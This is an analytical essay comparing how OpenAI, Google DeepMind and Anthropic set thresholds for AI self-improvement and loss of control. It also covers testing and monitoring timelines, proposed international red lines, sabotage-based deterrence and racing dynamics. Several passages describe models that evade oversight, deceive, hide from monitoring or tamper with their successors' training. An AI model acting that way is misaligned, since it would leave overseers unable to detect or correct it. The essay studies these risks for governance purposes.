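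OpenAI would consider a model Critical if it showed either of two signs. The first is an AI agent that does research better than people. The second, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, for instance four weeks, and that this pace can be sustained for several months. If the company watches for three months to confirm that pace, it builds about three more generations in the meantime, which would have taken well over a year at the 2024 pace.

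An AI agent that outdoes human researchers could trigger the halt sooner, if people agreed on what counts as outdoing them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's framework gives no criterion for "superhuman" and never defines the safeguards that would end the halt. It also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement.

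OpenAI is also deliberately working toward this threshold. Its chief scientist wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts building one first among the company's goals. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the post as saying OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". If the automated researcher is better than human researchers, it will meet the definition of Critical, so OpenAI has to work out the missing safeguards before then.

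Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. DeepMind recommends strong protection against theft at the lower level and stronger protection at the higher one. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing such a model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company.

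DeepMind does not require a safety case for further development, so it could train the next model before showing that the current one is safe to use. If DeepMind counts AI research as a high-risk use, requiring a safety case for that use would still slow the feedback loop, because its researchers could not use the current model to help develop the next one until DeepMind had shown that it was safe.

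| Company | What triggers the rule | What the company must do | How slow takeoff has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can replace all its researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed and is set to accelerate | Report the risks; delay only if its position relative to competitors meets certain conditions | Slow enough that a risk report every three to six months is still current |
| OpenAI | AI does research better than people, or progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months | Halt development until it has specified safeguards | Slow enough that several months at that speed do no lasting harm |
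| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can replace any research team | Strengthen security; make a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | Slow enough that early-warning tests catch the rise in time |

### Models that might evade control

DeepMind expects control to become uncertain before AI can automate research. Its lower threshold for misalignment covers "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this threshold when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out it significantly undermining human control without extra safeguards. DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the risk is too high. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new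 threshold but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

Anthropic's equivalent threshold covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Anthropic worries that such an AI could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by tampering with the training of its successors. Because the definition includes access, a model can cross the threshold when someone gives it new permissions, even if it hasn't become more capable. Anthropic's main commitment is to describe the risk and its monitoring in its public reports.

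The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists evading safeguards and surviving independently as research topics but gives them no thresholds of their own. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably establish whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

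The tiers are based on the assumption that a model's skill at work and skill at hiding grow together. AI abilities are uneven, however, and a model that hides extremely well but can't finish a long project wouldn't clearly fit any tier. This may be the most worrying kind of model, because its mediocre work would give its developers little reason to look closely.

All of these thresholds are far below the superintelligence at which Bostrom expected control to fail. They are precautionary, and a company can cross one without losing control. But they show that the leading developers no longer assume that AI will be safe to handle just because it is only at human level.

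### Testing first and adding safeguards afterwards

Most of these rules work in the same order: the company tests a model, finds that it has reached a threshold, and then adds safeguards. Suppose that a company tests every *T* months, needs *S* months to install new safeguards, and sets its alarm *B* months of ordinary progress below the danger point. If AI improves at *k* times the ordinary pace, the rule is sure to work only if:

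*B* ≥ *k*(*T* + *S*)

In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm level on one test, so the company doesn't respond until the next test, *T* months later. It then needs another *S* months to put the safeguards in place, while the model keeps improving.

With a test every six months and three months to install safeguards, the company needs a margin of nine months' progress at the ordinary pace. If progress doubles in speed, it needs eighteen months' worth, and if progress speeds up tenfold, it needs seven and a half years' worth. A company that kept its nine-month margin while progress doubled in speed could reach the danger point four and a half months after a reassuring test, six weeks before the next one.

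Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve as this margin. They should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company says it may test more often or move the alerts if progress makes the margin too small. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which effectively reduces *S*.

A margin between the alarm threshold and the danger point helps only if progress is continuous, because one large jump between tests can take a model past both. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan therefore relies on approximate continuity. That assumption doesn't limit how fast capability rises, so a model could improve smoothly and still pass both points between tests held six months apart.

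A company can partly solve this by testing after a fixed amount of progress. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements made after the main training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At twice that rate of progress, it takes less than four months, so the tests automatically come closer together.

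Good tests take time, however. Anthropic used to test every three months, but moved to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. Testing more often also doesn't shorten the time it takes to install safeguards, unless AI does that work too.

OpenAI went through this sequence with cybersecurity in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools only then. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the announcement, reports that much of the work with Astra was still on hold while staff moved it to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so.

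By then, other OpenAI agents had already broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High risk, and experts were arguing about whether a model had crossed the line into Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not cross that line, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works (Fortune, 2026). Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of software flaw.

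OpenAI has since made some of its safeguards permanent. Automated monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A permanent safeguard is already in place before the next test, but a model good enough at hiding may still get past it.

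Anthropic will wait a fixed 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The 14-day wait helps most in a fast takeoff, because it would halve the pace if a generation took two weeks but barely change it if a generation took six months.

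Even so, the company could put up to 26 generations a year to work. If each were twice as capable as the last, the wait alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The wait would give people a chance to find problems in each model before it helps build another, if two weeks is long enough to find them.

### Calls for a line across the industry

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. This line leaves developers free to build human-level AI. That makes sense if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes years, because governments would have time to see it coming and intervene. If automated research closes that gap within weeks, it may be too late by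 the time officials decide whether the ban applies.

In 2026, people inside the industry pushed for action earlier on the scale. Anthropic called for an option to slow down in June, and employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July. Both focused on automated research. An option to slow down is easier to accept because it doesn't commit anyone to a date or a capability level, but it has to exist before the acceleration starts. If rival companies only begin negotiating how to verify a pause once AI is making a year's progress every month, they will probably finish too late.

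The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also put the danger point at self-improvement. On 30 November 2026 he told a committee of MPs that AI was close to a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails for an international agreement:

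- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the wrong hands.

All four describe conditions that should hold at every capability level, and none sets a level at which development would have to stop. Governments could therefore agree on them without first agreeing on where control fails. But a developer could accept all four and still fully automate its research, as long as it said that people could step in.

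Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. Time horizons will be about ten times as long by then if they keep doubling every 3.6 months. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. US President Donald Trump, whose country is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's parent company, has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

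On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If AI tools made people more capable, the permitted level of AI could rise too. That suits a company that wants to keep building, but regulators would have to measure the changing capabilities of both people and AI, instead of AI alone.

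### Sabotage as a way to enforce a line

If governments can't agree on a treaty, they might still deter one another. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

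Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with barely any human supervision, as grounds for sabotage. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. A rival state would be alarmed because the project's owner might become powerful enough to dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and because a loss of control might cause a disaster that spread to other countries.

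This line is at the start of the recursive research loop, long before superintelligence, because a state that waited for superintelligence would be too late to deter it. The threat works only if a rival can notice the loop, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before it has gone too far. If research runs at ten times the ordinary pace, three months of hesitation allows two and a half years' worth of progress, which may leave enough time. At a hundred times the ordinary pace, the same three months allow twenty-five years' worth.

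Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether states could detect that such a line had been crossed and act in time. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but from outside, a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one that serves customers. The change may also be gradual, like the rise from 1% to 26% at Anthropic, which makes it hard to say what percentage would justify an attack. An attack might not end the project, since its owner could keep copies of the model elsewhere.

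Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered critics of the strategy by arguing that deterrence can work without a perfectly clear line or complete information, since states can spy on one another's AI projects and tell their rivals what they would not tolerate. That is a fair reply to the objection about visibility, because large AI projects employ many people and are hard to keep secret. It is less convincing about time. Spies might report a recursion within weeks, but leaders would still have to believe the report and accept the risk of war, and a very fast takeoff would leave them no time to check it.

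An unclear line could make a cautious government stop well short of it, or lead a nervous one to attack a project that people still had under control. The threat of attack is therefore most stable in a fairly slow takeoff, where rivals can verify what is happening and issue a warning first. In a fast takeoff, each side has a reason to strike early because it may not get a second chance.

### Racing towards an uncertain threshold

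A long window gives people time to make AI safe, but believing in one can also encourage them to put off stopping. A government that expects to lose control of AI next month has a strong reason to stop now, but if it thinks the danger is three years away, stopping now looks like giving its rivals a three-year lead for no benefit. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" also offers a safety argument for getting close to the control threshold, since the AI that would help most with safety research may be only slightly less capable than the AI that people can't control.

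Suppose that five developers estimate independently where control fails, that each is as likely to guess too high as too low, and that each plans to stop at its own estimate. The chance that at least one guesses too high is:

1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%

If one of five developers guesses that the threshold is higher than it is, that developer will cross it while believing that it has stopped in time. Even if the other four are careful, their caution doesn't protect anyone from this mistake. The developers' guesses would not be fully independent, since they read the same research, but it would be no safer if they all made the same mistake.

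Competition also reduces the margins that developers leave for error. If one company stops a year's progress short of its estimate, a rival that stops only six months short will have the better product. Anthropic says it won't bind itself unilaterally because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay in two situations, but neither covers the most dangerous situation, a close race against careless rivals. Fortune (2025) reported a similar exception at OpenAI, which said it might release a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

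The companies' different definitions make a shared line even harder to enforce. Suppose automation has tripled a developer's pace of progress and the pace is still rising. The developer has crossed Anthropic's line of twice the earlier pace, but not OpenAI's numerical line of five times. Whether it has crossed DeepMind's depends on what "substantially" means. The baseline matters too, because OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest period before AI contributed much. A developer accused of breaking a shared rule could therefore cite a credible definition under which it had complied.

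Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in "The Manhattan Trap" that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state would race because it believes that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it succeeds. The winner might also lose control of a system built in a hurry. Even a winner that kept control would give a small group so much power that the group could undermine the democracy the state set out to protect.

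Each of these dangers depends on how powerful people expect the technology to be. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be less decisive has less to fear from the race, but also less to gain by winning it. The argument is weaker against a leader who expects a decisive advantage and believes there will be enough time to make the AI safe. That leader still has to worry about an attack by a rival, but may consider the other risks manageable.

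Katzke and Futerman think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the others would too. States can gain that confidence only from a limit that outsiders can check. Outsiders can count chips and data centres more easily than they can determine how much of a company's research AI is doing, so the limit may have to apply to computing power and take effect well before anyone is sure that AI has become dangerous.
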